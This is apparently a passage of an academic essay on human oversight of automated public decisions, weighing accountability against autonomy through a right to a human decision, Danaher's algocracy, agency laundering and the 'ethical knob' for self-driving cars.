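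Taylor needed someone to correct a fact, but other people need an exception to a rule. The applicant might accept that the rules require a payslip but argue that they should not apply to him because his employer no longer exists. Designers can give software a way to accept corrected facts, but it is much harder to provide for exceptions nobody has thought of. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Koulu discusses, wants law to protect what is "incomputable about individual persons", and gives a vital role to people's ability to contest decisions.

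People also need to know roughly how institutions will respond to their own actions. If a man knows his benefit stops when he earns more than €600 in a month, he can decide whether an extra shift is worth it. If his benefit depends on a score that nobody can explain, he may avoid moving house or changing jobs in case either counts against him. He loses options this way even if the agency never refuses him anything.

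People's need to plan is a good argument for clear, public and stable criteria, but a weaker one for human decision-makers. A person could plan better around a program's published thresholds than around a caseworker whose standards vary with her mood.

### The caseworker's own judgement

A caseworker without discretion is passing on someone else's results rather than doing the job. Many people spend so much of their lives at work that using their own judgement there is a large part of acting on values they endorse. Under the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, which Koulu analyses, AI systems should support people at work and aim to create meaningful work.

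Her discretion also has value for others. General rules never anticipate every case, so somebody has to fit them to the person who applied.

Relying on automated advice can erode a caseworker's judgement even if her formal powers stay the same. Koulu draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge argues that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. In a welfare office, simple files teach a new caseworker what an ordinary application looks like. If software handles those files, she sees only the unusual ones and has little to compare them with. Koulu also cites Madeleine Elish, who studied accidents in aviation and nuclear power and notes that skills atrophy when automation takes over.

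*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes an extreme case. Amazon stocked some of its warehouses with a "chaotic storage algorithm", which put each item wherever there was free shelf space. This was apparently much more efficient than grouping similar items together, but it meant workers could not find anything unless an algorithm plotted their route. Even if a worker were free to ignore the route, he would have no other way to find the item. Similarly, a caseworker who may override a score but cannot reconstruct how the software produced it doesn't know which scores to doubt.

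Sometimes deference also improves the results. Danaher describes human-computer chess teams of that period in which top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. If benefit decisions worked like this, the agency would get its best results from the caseworkers who had given up the most judgement.

The caseworker's claim to autonomy is limited because other people bear the consequences of her decisions. Unlike a painter, a caseworker or a judge needs a justification beyond wanting to follow her own judgement. Huq gives the example of federal sentencing in the United States. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by holding that the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound them. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled, so a defendant's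 sentence depended more on which judge he got.

### Danaher and the threat of algocracy

Danaher is mainly concerned with the public. By "algocracy" he means a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information used to make decisions, and so structure and constrain how people can take part in it. He intends the word to be neutral and doesn't use it to mean that computers seize power. A tax office that uses data-mining to choose whom to audit is already partly algocratic.

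He separates the privacy worry that such systems gather people's data covertly from the worry that they work in ways human reason cannot follow. He thinks the second is at least as serious because it affects whether the state may rightfully exercise power over people.

Danaher's argument borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who wrote about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if some political outcomes are better than others, and some people know more about how to reach them, putting those people in charge doesn't necessarily make a procedure more legitimate. People subject to a procedure must be able to understand and accept the reasons for it, and expertise doesn't guarantee that. Danaher applies this argument to algorithms instead of experts. A government may adopt algorithms because they are faster and more accurate, and then find that people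 can no longer take part in its decisions or understand them as they did before. If legitimacy requires participation and comprehension, the government has lost some legitimacy.

Danaher argues that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they can scrutinise the factors behind the system's success. They don't need every technical detail, but they need to know more than that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders. In the welfare office, people would need to know that a missing payslip counts heavily against them, as well as that the software detects ineligible applicants, so that they could argue about whether it should count so heavily.

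This is difficult because companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning can produce rules that even the programmers cannot interpret, and each new algorithm usually builds on many others. A determined citizen might understand one program and still not know how the programs together produced a refusal.

Danaher judges legitimacy by both procedures and outcomes, so he has to weigh the loss of participation against the benefits of these systems. The systems can help an understaffed tax office find evaders, and careful design might reduce the bias that affects human decisions. He does not conclude that governments should dismantle them. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, a later handbook chapter, similarly holds that algorithmic governance can both emancipate and enslave people.

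He also doubts that human review would solve the problem. If nobody can interpret the software, the reviewer can't either. If only specialists can, citizens and courts must rely on what the specialists tell them, and the threat of algocracy becomes a threat of epistocracy. He considers giving each citizen software to interpret the government's software. But most people could not build it, so they would depend on whoever did, and they might defer to their own software instead of the government's.

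The weak point of this argument is its requirement that people understand the decisions that affect them, because human institutions often fail to meet it too. Few people understand the tax code, and Huq notes that a criminal defendant may find a court as baffling as an algorithm. Danaher replies that the present reliance on experts is a compromise that societies should improve on if they can. A statute that most people haven't read also differs from a machine-learned rule that nobody can state, since a legislature can debate and amend the statute.

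Putting a caseworker in charge of each file does little about this, because it gives citizens no say over the criteria. According to Huq, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, in 2018 to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human decisions. The city then found bad pipes at a far lower rate. The public exercised control over whether to use the tool at all, but defective pipes went unfound as a result.

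### Koulu on the fear of losing agency

The EU has made human autonomy an official reason for oversight. Koulu examines three policy documents: the European Commission's 2018 strategy on AI, its expert group's 2019 guidelines, and a Commission communication from the same year. The guidelines say that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", and present human oversight as a way to prevent this.

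Koulu works backwards from a proposed solution to the problem it assumes. If the solution is human oversight, the assumed problem is that technology is taking control away from people. The wording of the documents fits this reading. They describe AI systems as acting, learning and threatening, but mostly leave out the people who build, sell and choose to use the systems. The humans they do mention are abstractions, such as the user whose autonomy is at risk and the overseer who will protect it. The guidelines don't discuss how well overseers perform, when they should intervene or what expertise they need.

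This gap is hard to explain if the only purpose of oversight was to catch errors, because decades of research had already shown that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. Koulu suggests that the demand for oversight reflects a fear of losing human agency and promises control in return. It may also help to legitimise automation. The law has always attributed decisions to people, or to fictions of people such as corporations, and keeping a human in the loop allows this to continue.

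This interpretation of the wording cannot establish what the drafters feared, and Koulu acknowledges that the documents also describe the problem in other ways. But it does show that the guidelines move from the autonomy of everyone who deals with an AI system to powers for an overseer, without explaining how the overseer's powers make the others more autonomous.

### The dispute over a right to a human decision

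Lawmakers have sometimes given individuals a right to a human decision. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany traces this right to a French law of 1978, long before its best-known version in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Versions of the right now exist in China, some US states and an African Union treaty. According to *The right to human decision*, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right, with relatively little public attention.

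Huq asks what could justify a right to a human decision. Since people are involved somewhere in every automated system, he argues that the right is meaningful only if it guarantees human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. He considers the possible justifications and finds none that supports a general right.

He quickly rejects accuracy as a goal of human control, because he thinks the available evidence suggests that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people do on tasks that both can perform.

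Huq has more trouble with participation. He looks for a place where American law already protects it for its own sake, and considers the right to a lawyer. Defendants may choose their counsel or represent themselves, even if this doesn't help their case. But most let a lawyer speak for them, so Huq thinks the law protects their choice of an agent rather than their personal involvement.

Huq also denies that human officials necessarily treat people with more dignity. Applicants may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who judges them in a few minutes and may dislike them for a bad reason. With a machine, they at least avoid an official's contempt. Another program may also explain the algorithm to them better than an official could. Nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is discretionary by definition. Huq suspects that the remaining objection may be little more than an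 aesthetic preference about how to deal with the state.

Catherine Taylor's case is harder to dismiss because she had a reason to give and needed someone to hear it. Huq accepts that human review helped her, but he objects that a general right to review might make things worse overall, since reviewers make new mistakes while correcting old ones.

Suppose, for example, that the software decides 1,000 applications. It refuses 300, 30 of them wrongly, and grants 700, 20 of them wrongly. Officials then review every refusal. They correct 20 of the 30 wrongful refusals but also grant the benefit to 25 people who are not entitled to it.

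| | Software alone | With human review of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 30 | 10 |
| Wrongful grants | 20 | 45 |
| All errors | 50 | 55 |

Total errors have risen by 10%, which is Huq's worry, but wrongful refusals have fallen by two-thirds. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, the weighted total falls from 80 to 65. Huq finds it hard to see why anyone would want a higher and unevenly distributed error rate unless the machine was biased to begin with. But a legislature could have a good reason if it considers leaving an entitled person without food worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, much as criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free.

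Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues for the same kind of right, which it distinguishes from a right to a correct decision. In its example, wealthy parents appeal against their children's deservedly low grades, and fallible reviewers might wrongly raise some of them. The article therefore argues that review should focus on the tool's overall performance.

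In statistics, a score is well calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens. For example, among people with an 80% predicted chance of being ineligible, about 80% are ineligible. Huq wants his right to address due process, privacy and discrimination too, so he must mean more than statistical calibration. But statistical calibration alone does not resolve the applicant's complaint. If the agency refuses everyone with a score of 80%, about one in five of them is entitled to the benefit, and even a perfectly calibrated score gives those people no way to show it.

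### What accuracy leaves out

Shany lists the moral reasons lawmakers have given for a right to a human decision. Better software might reduce some of the problems they cite, such as arbitrariness and discrimination. But a lower error rate would not answer their objections that people cannot take part in automated decisions, that these decisions lack democratic legitimacy, and that they replace human beings with their "data shadows".

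This list shows that the right was never only about accuracy. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) mostly examines how people have justified the right and compares this with how they have justified other human rights. Huq asks whether the justifications succeed, and a list of popular justifications can't answer that question.

Shany argues in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that the power to decide someone's fate implies a hierarchy. Letting a machine decide may therefore suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. A right to bring the matter before a person would reaffirm the applicant's social status.

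The hierarchy is real, but the machine is probably not at the top of it. The agency bought the software and can switch it off. The agency has power over the applicant, and it has the same power when a caseworker signs the letter. Shany's argument works better as a claim about what automation expresses. An agency that won't have anyone spend ten minutes on a decision about a man's livelihood shows him fairly clearly that he matters little to it.

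Such meanings can change. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation, and Shany ties the importance of human treatment to "the present transitional phase". Huq, unlike Shany, doubts that a preference this contingent can support a right. But many obligations depend on convention. For example, it is insulting to dismiss an employee of thirty years by text message, and employers aren't entitled to do it now just because people might someday stop minding.

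The deeper disagreement is about legitimacy. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan holds that law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because they can take part in it as responsible equals. Huq concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to this. He offers no theory of the state's legitimacy, only the view that a requirement of personal involvement is not compelling in general. Danaher's argument starts from a premise much like the one Huq sets aside. Someone who accepts that premise can agree with everything Huq says about error rates and still object to automated decisions.

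### Why would an official protect the applicant's autonomy?

When a caseworker, rather than software, decides an applicant's case, the applicant is governed by someone else, which people usually contrast with self-government. The caseworker's values may even be further from the applicant's than the software's rules are.

A human reviewer can help the person affected by an automated decision by responding to him. If she reads his letter, asks a question and can change the result, he has some influence on the decision even though he doesn't make it. If she only checks that the software ran correctly, he has none. A right to a human decision therefore protects him only if it includes a right to be heard by someone who can act on what she hears.

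Software may be able to do part of this. Huq wrote in 2020 about tools that sort people by predicted risk, and such tools do not use applicants' letters. Current language models can read a letter, ask about the payslip and pass on the answer. This weakens the claim that only a person can take in what an applicant has to say, but it does less to explain who may decide that an unforeseen reason should count. Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. They add that people often review algorithmic output badly, which is a reason to doubt that a reviewer will supply what the software lacks.

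Being judged by an equal may also be valuable. The caseworker lives under the same laws as the applicant and could lose her own job and need the same benefit. When she refuses him, she has to be willing to defend a rule that could apply to her. This would give him a reason to prefer a human decision even if a program listened just as well. But it depends on her seeing him as an equal, and she may not, as in Huq's example of the hostile official.

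Letting the applicant choose whether a person or a machine decides is a simpler way to connect human control to his autonomy. Shany grants that some people would rather have a machine decide. Someone who is ashamed of his debts, or who expects prejudice, may be relieved that no stranger will read his file. If he can choose, the law respects his preference either way, and his autonomy lies in making the choice, not in any special quality of the official. Huq's own reading of the right to counsel gives this some support, because he thinks the right protects a defendant's choice of who will act for him. The comparison isn't exact, because defendants choose their lawyers but not their judges.

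Shany notes that some versions of the right to a human decision ban certain automated decisions outright, while others let people opt out or appeal afterwards. A ban protects people who would not dare to ask for a human, but it takes the choice away from those who prefer an automated decision. An opt-out preserves that choice, provided that both options are realistic. An applicant whose rent is due within days has little choice but to use the software if it answers in a day and a caseworker takes nine months.

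## The view that each goal depends on the other

Several writers think accountability and autonomy each depend on the other. They therefore doubt that an agency could achieve the two separately, with a strict tribunal for accountability and a right to opt out for autonomy. If these writers are right, a legislature that wants either goal will have to provide for both.

The claim that accountability needs autonomy can mean that accountability is impossible without autonomy. It can also mean only that autonomy is a good reason to want accountability, even though people can have accountability without autonomy. Most of the arguments support this weaker claim better than the stronger one.

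### Does the overseer need autonomy?

Wagner argues that people whose rights a decision has violated have to find out who is at fault to get redress. Rubber-stamping makes this harder because a person formally takes a decision that the software has already settled. That person gets the blame, and nobody changes the software because nobody treats it as the source of the decision. Wagner concludes that having a person in the loop safeguards human rights only where the system "actually systematically gives humans autonomy in making decisions", and may otherwise do harm.

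Wagner's clearest case is the self-driving car. When he wrote, in 2019, the law typically still required a driver who could take over if something went wrong. Research he cites found that people need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and nearly a kilometre in 35. Drivers also struggle to anticipate the software's failures, because it tends to misidentify objects, whereas human drivers tend to fail through lapses of attention. Amateurs have no training in spotting the software's errors. Wagner thinks the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident.

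He considers a proposal by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor to give cars an "ethical knob" that would let the driver choose in advance how selfishly or altruistically the car behaves. Her control would then match her liability more closely, but she would still be liable.

Border police use software that combines travellers' booking data (passenger name records) with other information, such as social media data from private companies. The software estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a group such as drug smugglers, and officers choose the probability above which they check someone. In theory an officer can ignore the result, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely in practice, partly because the police use every search, including those that find nothing, to calibrate the software.

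Wagner's evidence for the border case is thin. Frontex, the EU border agency, estimated that an officer has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure covers travellers in general, and Wagner only infers that officers would not have much longer for someone the software has flagged. He also claims that officers follow every lead and that they, unlike the software's developers, are personally liable for mistakes. He bases these claims partly on conversations with people who know the system.

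Facebook's outsourced content moderators typically had a few seconds for each post. Some in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. Software selected the posts moderators saw, using factors such as the number of complaints, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept moderators partly because software could not yet do the work, and partly to suggest that people were making the decisions.

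Wagner thinks the law makes this worse by treating either the human or the machine as the one at fault, which he calls "binary liability". He read EU data protection law as applying its special safeguards only to fully automated decisions, so a company could try to escape them by adding a person who clicked "approve". He wants the law to examine the person and the software together, and to match people's liability to the agency they really have.

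Wagner uses aviation as his model. An EU regulation of 2014 calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff do not face punishment for conduct that fits their training and experience, although gross negligence remains punishable. He also cites court decisions on aviation that focus on the organisation's liability and on improving the whole system.

Wagner's cases show convincingly that it is unfair to blame someone for a decision she had no time to make. They show less about autonomy, a word he uses almost interchangeably with "agency", because his drivers, officers and moderators lack more basic things, such as time, training and a real chance to disagree. Suppose a border officer had ten minutes, the full file and the power to let a passenger go, but had to decide by a rule she disliked. It would be fair to hold her accountable for whether she applied the rule correctly, even though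 she was not acting on her own values.

The aviation example counts against the strict version of the claim. If an airline has to answer for an accident that its pilot could not have prevented, the victims can hold the airline accountable regardless of the pilot's autonomy. Wagner's proposal to extend the rules on full automation to quasi-automation also counts against it. A moderator might still have only a few seconds per post, but the people whose posts she removed would gain the safeguards. Wagner hopes that companies would give their staff more time and training to avoid those rules, but they might equally dismiss the staff and accept the rules.

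### What people need to know to run their own lives

The affected person's autonomy is a more promising basis for accountability. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a chapter of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that respect for people's autonomy is why organisations owe them information about the systems used to judge them.

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her apartment, so the manager of the complex had the company CoreLogic screen him. CoreLogic's software reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, but not what it was for, when it dated from or how the case had ended. Mikhail had never been convicted of anything. The manager turned him down and could not have told Carmen why, because CoreLogic had not supplied the reason.

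Rubel and colleagues think Carmen lost two kinds of agency. She lost practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, because she could not contest an accusation without knowing what it was. She also lost cognitive agency, the ability to form one's own understanding of important parts of one's life, which matters even when a person can do nothing about the result. If she had known that the check was automated and had ignored her son's condition, she could at least have judged the refusal in light of those facts.

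Practical agency supports a claim to information when a system has restricted what someone can do in a significant part of life, and the information would help him correct or reduce the effects. The claim from cognitive agency applies even if he can't change anything, but requires less detail. It might be enough to tell him that software was involved, which factors mattered and what its main limitations are. Both claims are stronger when the system purports to judge people on things they are responsible for, such as crimes. The practical claim is stronger still when the system also makes errors. Rubel and colleagues call the claims "defeasible", meaning other considerations, such as the cost of providing the information, can outweigh them.

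In the welfare office, the practical claim would entitle the man to know that a missing payslip counts heavily against applicants, because he could respond by sending his employer's letter again. If he can no longer change the result, he still has the cognitive claim.

Rubel and colleagues don't think this entitles everybody to information about everything. They say the practical claim doesn't extend to music recommendations or suggested driving routes, and that airline prices are a close call. They accept that most people will never use the information. But few patients refuse treatment either, and respect for their autonomy still requires doctors to inform them.

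Information alone does not amount to accountability. Before the mistake that cost Catherine Taylor of Arkansas her housing assistance, the Red Cross had turned down her job application because another background check confused her with a namesake. She learned of the error and then found that at least ten other companies had inaccurate reports about her. Several refused to correct them, and one had an explicit policy of not changing records when people pointed out errors. Taylor could do little with the information she had, so Rubel and colleagues add a claim to correct false data. That claim does little for the affected person unless somebody has to answer for ignoring it, so here the person's autonomy comes close to requiring accountability.

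### Agency laundering

An organisation can also give people an explanation that hides its own part in a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, another part of the same book, hold that being morally responsible for something means that others may demand one's reasons for it. Hiding one's part in a decision, which they call agency laundering, prevents others from making that demand effectively. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals hide the source of cash by mixing it with legitimate income.

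The Houston school district used a program called EVAAS, which estimates teachers' effectiveness from their students' test scores, and dismissed teachers whom it rated as ineffective. Rubel and colleagues find all five conditions of agency laundering in this case:

1. The district was morally responsible for hiring, firing and promoting teachers.
2. It gave the software a causal role in those decisions.
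3. It attributed morally relevant qualities to the software, such as reliability.
4. In this way, it obscured its own causal role.
5. As a result, it failed to account adequately for the dismissals.

The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. Even a reliable measure of progress is not a measure of each teacher's contribution to it, which was the district's basis for dismissing teachers. The American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the scores. Teachers also could not check their ratings, because the scores were so interconnected that recalculating one meant recalculating all of them, at great expense. The district told teachers who lost their jobs that they were ineffective, when it would have been more honest to say that it had chosen to judge them by something they barely influenced.

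Laundering differs from honest delegation in that it lacks an adequate account. Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the Wisconsin case of Loomis, a defendant whose judge saw his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence, but it prohibited courts from relying on the score alone. Rubel and colleagues do not consider this laundering because the judge still had to give his own reasons, though they concede that he may have been rationalising the program's result.

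A company can also launder its agency through a person. If a driver has too little time to prevent a crash, her presence may draw attention away from the company that put her there. Rubel and colleagues say that the humans in Wagner's cases are causally responsible but not morally liable, because they lack "capacity responsibility", which requires access to the relevant information, among other things.

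Even an appeal to a responsibility gap can be a form of laundering. Suppose a toy robot that learns from its surroundings knocks over a child. The manufacturer might claim that nobody could have predicted the robot's behavior, even though the manufacturer decided to sell an inadequately tested robot heavy and mobile enough to injure a toddler.

Wagner writes that humans and technology both bear some responsibility for their joint decisions. Rubel and colleagues deny that a technical system can be morally responsible. Their view seems right, because a program cannot explain its intentions to Houston's teachers or be moved by their complaint. Any fault Wagner assigns to the software must therefore fall on the people and organisations that built it or chose to use it.

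Rubel and colleagues give a good reason to want accountability, which is that people cannot understand a decision or contest it properly without the real reasons for it. But accountability has other purposes, such as deterring carelessness, and it can exist without serving anyone's autonomy. An auditor could question Houston's officials and fine the district without any teacher learning more about her rating. CoreLogic could also tell Carmen Arroyo everything about her son's record, so that she understood what had happened to her, and still face no consequences for the mistake.

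### Control of a decision and control of technology

Abbink and colleagues, editors of the 2024 *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control*, trace two of the concept's ideals to older worries about determinism: the moral ideal of individual responsibility and the political ideal of social control over technology.

Philosophers have long asked how people can be responsible for their actions if God, physics, genes or their upbringing determines what they do. If every cause of an action excused it, nobody would ever be to blame. Software gives people another possible excuse, and the moral ideal is a response to it.

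The political ideal responds to technological determinism, the doctrine that technology is the main force shaping human life and social relations. Abbink and colleagues quote Karl Marx as saying that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill produces one with industrial capitalists, though they note that scholars dispute whether Marx was a determinist. If the doctrine is true, individual goodwill makes little difference to where technology leads. People have tried to regain some influence through ethical and legal frameworks for innovation and through methods for designing public values into technology.

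The two ideals are related in that both oppose the idea that events are beyond human control. But they differ in who should have control and over what. The moral ideal concerns, for example, a caseworker's control over a refusal, while the political ideal concerns citizens' control over whether agencies use software in such decisions and what it may do.

An agency could achieve either goal without the other. Its caseworkers might fully control every file while a single supplier that no legislature supervises decides how benefit software develops across the country. Or a parliament might ban software from refusing benefits, yet six clerks might still contribute to a wrongful refusal that none of them can fairly be held responsible for.

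More control is not always good for the person who receives it. In another contribution to the handbook, *Too Much Control* (2022), Di Nucci argues that too much control in healthcare can shift blame and guilt onto patients. Something similar could happen if a benefit agency had applicants enter and certify all their own data in an online form. Applicants would have more control over their files, but after a wrongful refusal the agency could blame them for filling in the form badly.

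Santoni de Sio (2024), in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, connects responsibility and autonomy more closely by treating a loss of responsibility as a threat to freedom. He worries that AI may make people less able to control their decisions and be responsible for them. He also lists two other risks, that employers will gain new ways to dominate workers and that governments and technology companies will gain more power to steer political debate.

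Responsibility seems to be part of living as a self-governing adult. Rubel and colleagues quote the philosopher Marina Oshana, who describes an autonomous person as "positioned to assume the costs and the benefits of her choices". An agency that shielded its caseworker from every criticism because the software had advised her would be treating her rather like a child.

But taking responsibility for one's choices is different from being accountable to a body that can impose consequences. A hermit can take responsibility without having anyone to answer to. The word "freedom" also covers so many things that applying it to both goals does little to show that each depends on the other. In *Book launch*, an interview by Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum (2024), Santoni de Sio says he wanted the book to address the philosophical challenge of how different concepts of freedom relate to each other and apply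 to different domains.

### Can either exist without the other?

A clerk might have to refuse every application that arrives after 31 March, with no power to make exceptions even if she thinks the deadline is cruel. If she refuses an application that arrived on 30 March, a tribunal can ask her to explain the date stamp, and her employer can discipline her. She is accountable despite having very little autonomy in her work.

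Someone who thinks accountability depends on autonomy could reply that the clerk is still autonomous in a deeper sense, since she can understand the rule, think about it and resign. This is true, and nobody could hold her accountable if she couldn't respond to reasons. But adults have that capacity in almost any job, so it gives the agency no reason to grant her the discretion that Wagner wants for people in the loop. To be held fairly accountable for applying the deadline, she needs to see the date and be able to accept applications that arrive on time.

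Autonomy without accountability is even easier to imagine. An official whose decisions nobody may review can act entirely on her own values. The table distinguishes her position from that of the applicant and the public.

| Whose autonomy | Can there be accountability without it? | Can it exist if nobody answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's | Yes, she can answer for applying a fixed rule, or the agency can answer instead | Yes, if nobody can review her discretion |
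| The affected person's | Yes, an auditor can sanction the agency without involving him | Yes, but insecurely |
| The public's | Yes, an unelected regulator can hold an agency to rules that citizens had no part in making | Hardly, because citizens govern through officials |

When an agency never answers for its mistakes, the affected person's autonomy is insecure because it depends on luck. A man who understands the criteria, has savings and receives the right decision can still plan his life. If the agency then makes a mistake about him, he is in Catherine Taylor's position. He may get by on his savings, but he cannot make anyone correct the mistake.

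Autonomy depends on accountability most strongly in the case of the public. Citizens don't decide benefit claims themselves, so they govern the agency by making rules and entrusting officials to apply them. If nobody can make those officials explain what they did, citizens cannot tell whether the agency is following their rules or a threshold that a contractor chose. Accountability is therefore a necessary part of collective self-government, though not sufficient for it.

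Rubel and colleagues use the term "democratic agency" for access to the information that citizens need to legitimize democratic authority. They apply it to private companies too. Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people more often produced advertisements suggesting an arrest record, whether or not the person had one. White people had little personal stake in this, but Rubel and colleagues think they also had a claim to know, because how such an influential company treats people of different races is a democratic concern.

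For the caseworker and the applicant, the goals are connected mainly because some measures serve both. If the agency puts the applicant's letter on the caseworker's screen and gives her time to read it, she can form her own judgement, he can influence the result, and it becomes fairer to hold her accountable for it. Other measures serve only one goal. A log of every change to the software's threshold helps a tribunal find out who made a mistake, but it gives the caseworker no more room for judgement. Letting applicants choose whether a person or a program decides their case respects their preferences, but it doesn't determine who is accountable when the program is wrong.

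## The view that the two goals conflict

Some measures help one goal but harm the other. A full record of a caseworker's day, for example, makes it easier to hold her accountable, but the constant observation reduces her autonomy.

### Discretion and equal treatment

Suppose a caseworker reads a letter saying that an applicant's employer went bankrupt, and grants the benefit against the software's advice. A colleague reads a nearly identical letter from another applicant and refuses the benefit. Both used their own judgement, and the rules may have allowed either decision. The second applicant could not have predicted his refusal, and a tribunal will struggle to say which caseworker was wrong.

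Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, examine this problem in light of public officials' legal obligations. Discretion lets officials consider circumstances that lawmakers did not foresee, but it may also lead them to treat similar people differently. Software with fixed rules gives the same output for the same input, and an auditor can rerun its decisions but not a caseworker's. Any freedom the caseworker gains therefore seems to reduce the applicant's ability to plan and the tribunal's ability to check her work.

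However, the law does not always favour uniformity. Mitrou and colleagues cite Cobbe's argument that officials with discretion may act unlawfully if they apply the same criteria to everyone without considering the particular situation. Software isn't always uniform either, since a program that keeps learning from new data may refuse an application in September that it would have granted in March.

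The best way to reduce the conflict is to let the caseworker depart from the advice but require her to explain why. She might point to an error in the data, a limit of the algorithm, a circumstance the data do not capture, or a different reading of the rules. Mitrou and colleagues note that officials who exercise discretion must explain the considerations behind it when they give reasons, and that they owe more transparency and accountability than officials without discretion. A tribunal could then compare the explanations in the two bankruptcy cases, even though it could not reproduce how either caseworker decided.

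Giving reasons makes a decision easier to review, but it doesn't make the decision predictable. The agency could publish its past reasons so that applicants know how it has treated people like them. Each published decision would leave the next caseworker a little less freedom, because she would have to follow it or explain why she didn't, as judges do with precedent.

Mitrou and colleagues would accept full automation only where officials have little or no discretion and nobody can reasonably expect negative effects on people. Automatically refusing someone a benefit would fail the second condition, even if the rule were as simple as an income limit. That condition seems too strict if applicants can quickly get a person to correct a mistake.

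### People who would rather have a machine

Requiring a human to decide overrides the wishes of applicants who would rather have a machine decide. Mitrou and colleagues report research in which people trusted machines less than human experts but more than human non-experts. An applicant who expects a new clerk to spend 7.5 minutes on his file might reasonably prefer the software.

Some decisions are meant to be made without human judgement. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives the example of lotteries that allocate large burdens or benefits, where people may want nobody to judge who is more deserving. Suppose a city draws lots to distribute 50 subsidised flats among 2,000 eligible families. An official who could override the draw for a family she found sympathetic would defeat its purpose.

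Those who favour compulsion can reply that accountability does not belong to the applicant alone, so he has no right to waive it. Suppose the software would mishandle 30 out of 1,000 applications because it cannot read employers' letters, and 900 of the applicants choose it. If the 30 applications are spread evenly, caseworkers will see only about three of them. They may take much longer to notice the problem, and other applicants will suffer in the meantime.

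But the agency can stay accountable without making a caseworker decide every application. In the housing lottery, an official can answer for whether the draw was honest, even though nobody decides who wins. Similarly, an official can answer for the benefit software while applicants choose whether to use it. EU data protection law already lets people consent to some fully automated decisions. Staff could check a random sample of the software's decisions to find errors.

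Random checks don't completely remove the conflict. Someone who chose the software because he was ashamed of his debts may still find that a stranger has read his file. The agency can remove his name and warn him about the checks in advance, but people cannot check automated files for mistakes without reading some of them.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider self-driving cars in accidents where someone is likely to die. In one case, the car can either stay on course and kill a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. They propose a knob that lets the passenger choose beforehand whose life the car should favour. The altruistic setting favours other people, the egoistic setting favours the passenger, and the impartial setting gives all lives equal weight.

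Another proposed version of the knob has continuous settings, because real accidents involve probabilities. If the passenger gives his own life a weight of *x*, a pedestrian's life has a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the action with the lower result.

| Weight of passenger / pedestrian | Passenger's risk if car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if car goes straight | Weighted harm of swerving / going straight | Car's choice |
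|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 / 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 / 0.28 | Go straight |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 / 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 / 0.05 | Go straight |

In the last row, the car kills the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be lawful and leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

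The knob also changes who is liable. A human driver who saves himself by sacrificing a pedestrian may be able to plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance has a weaker defence, because she is not in danger. By setting the knob, the passenger takes on roughly the driver's legal position. He may escape criminal punishment but still have to pay compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect an egoistic setting to raise his insurance premium. The manufacturer would in principle bear no more liability than it does for an ordinary car, and they think this could make it easier to bring self-driving cars to market.

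This arrangement suits the manufacturer. The choice seems to give the passenger more autonomy, but it also makes him the person to blame. Contissa and colleagues themselves call the choice a "task (and burden)". *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives a related reason for keeping a person in the loop, which is that someone will bear the consequences of mistakes and so have an incentive to minimise them. A company could exploit this by giving its customers choices mainly to make them bear the consequences, turning them into what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

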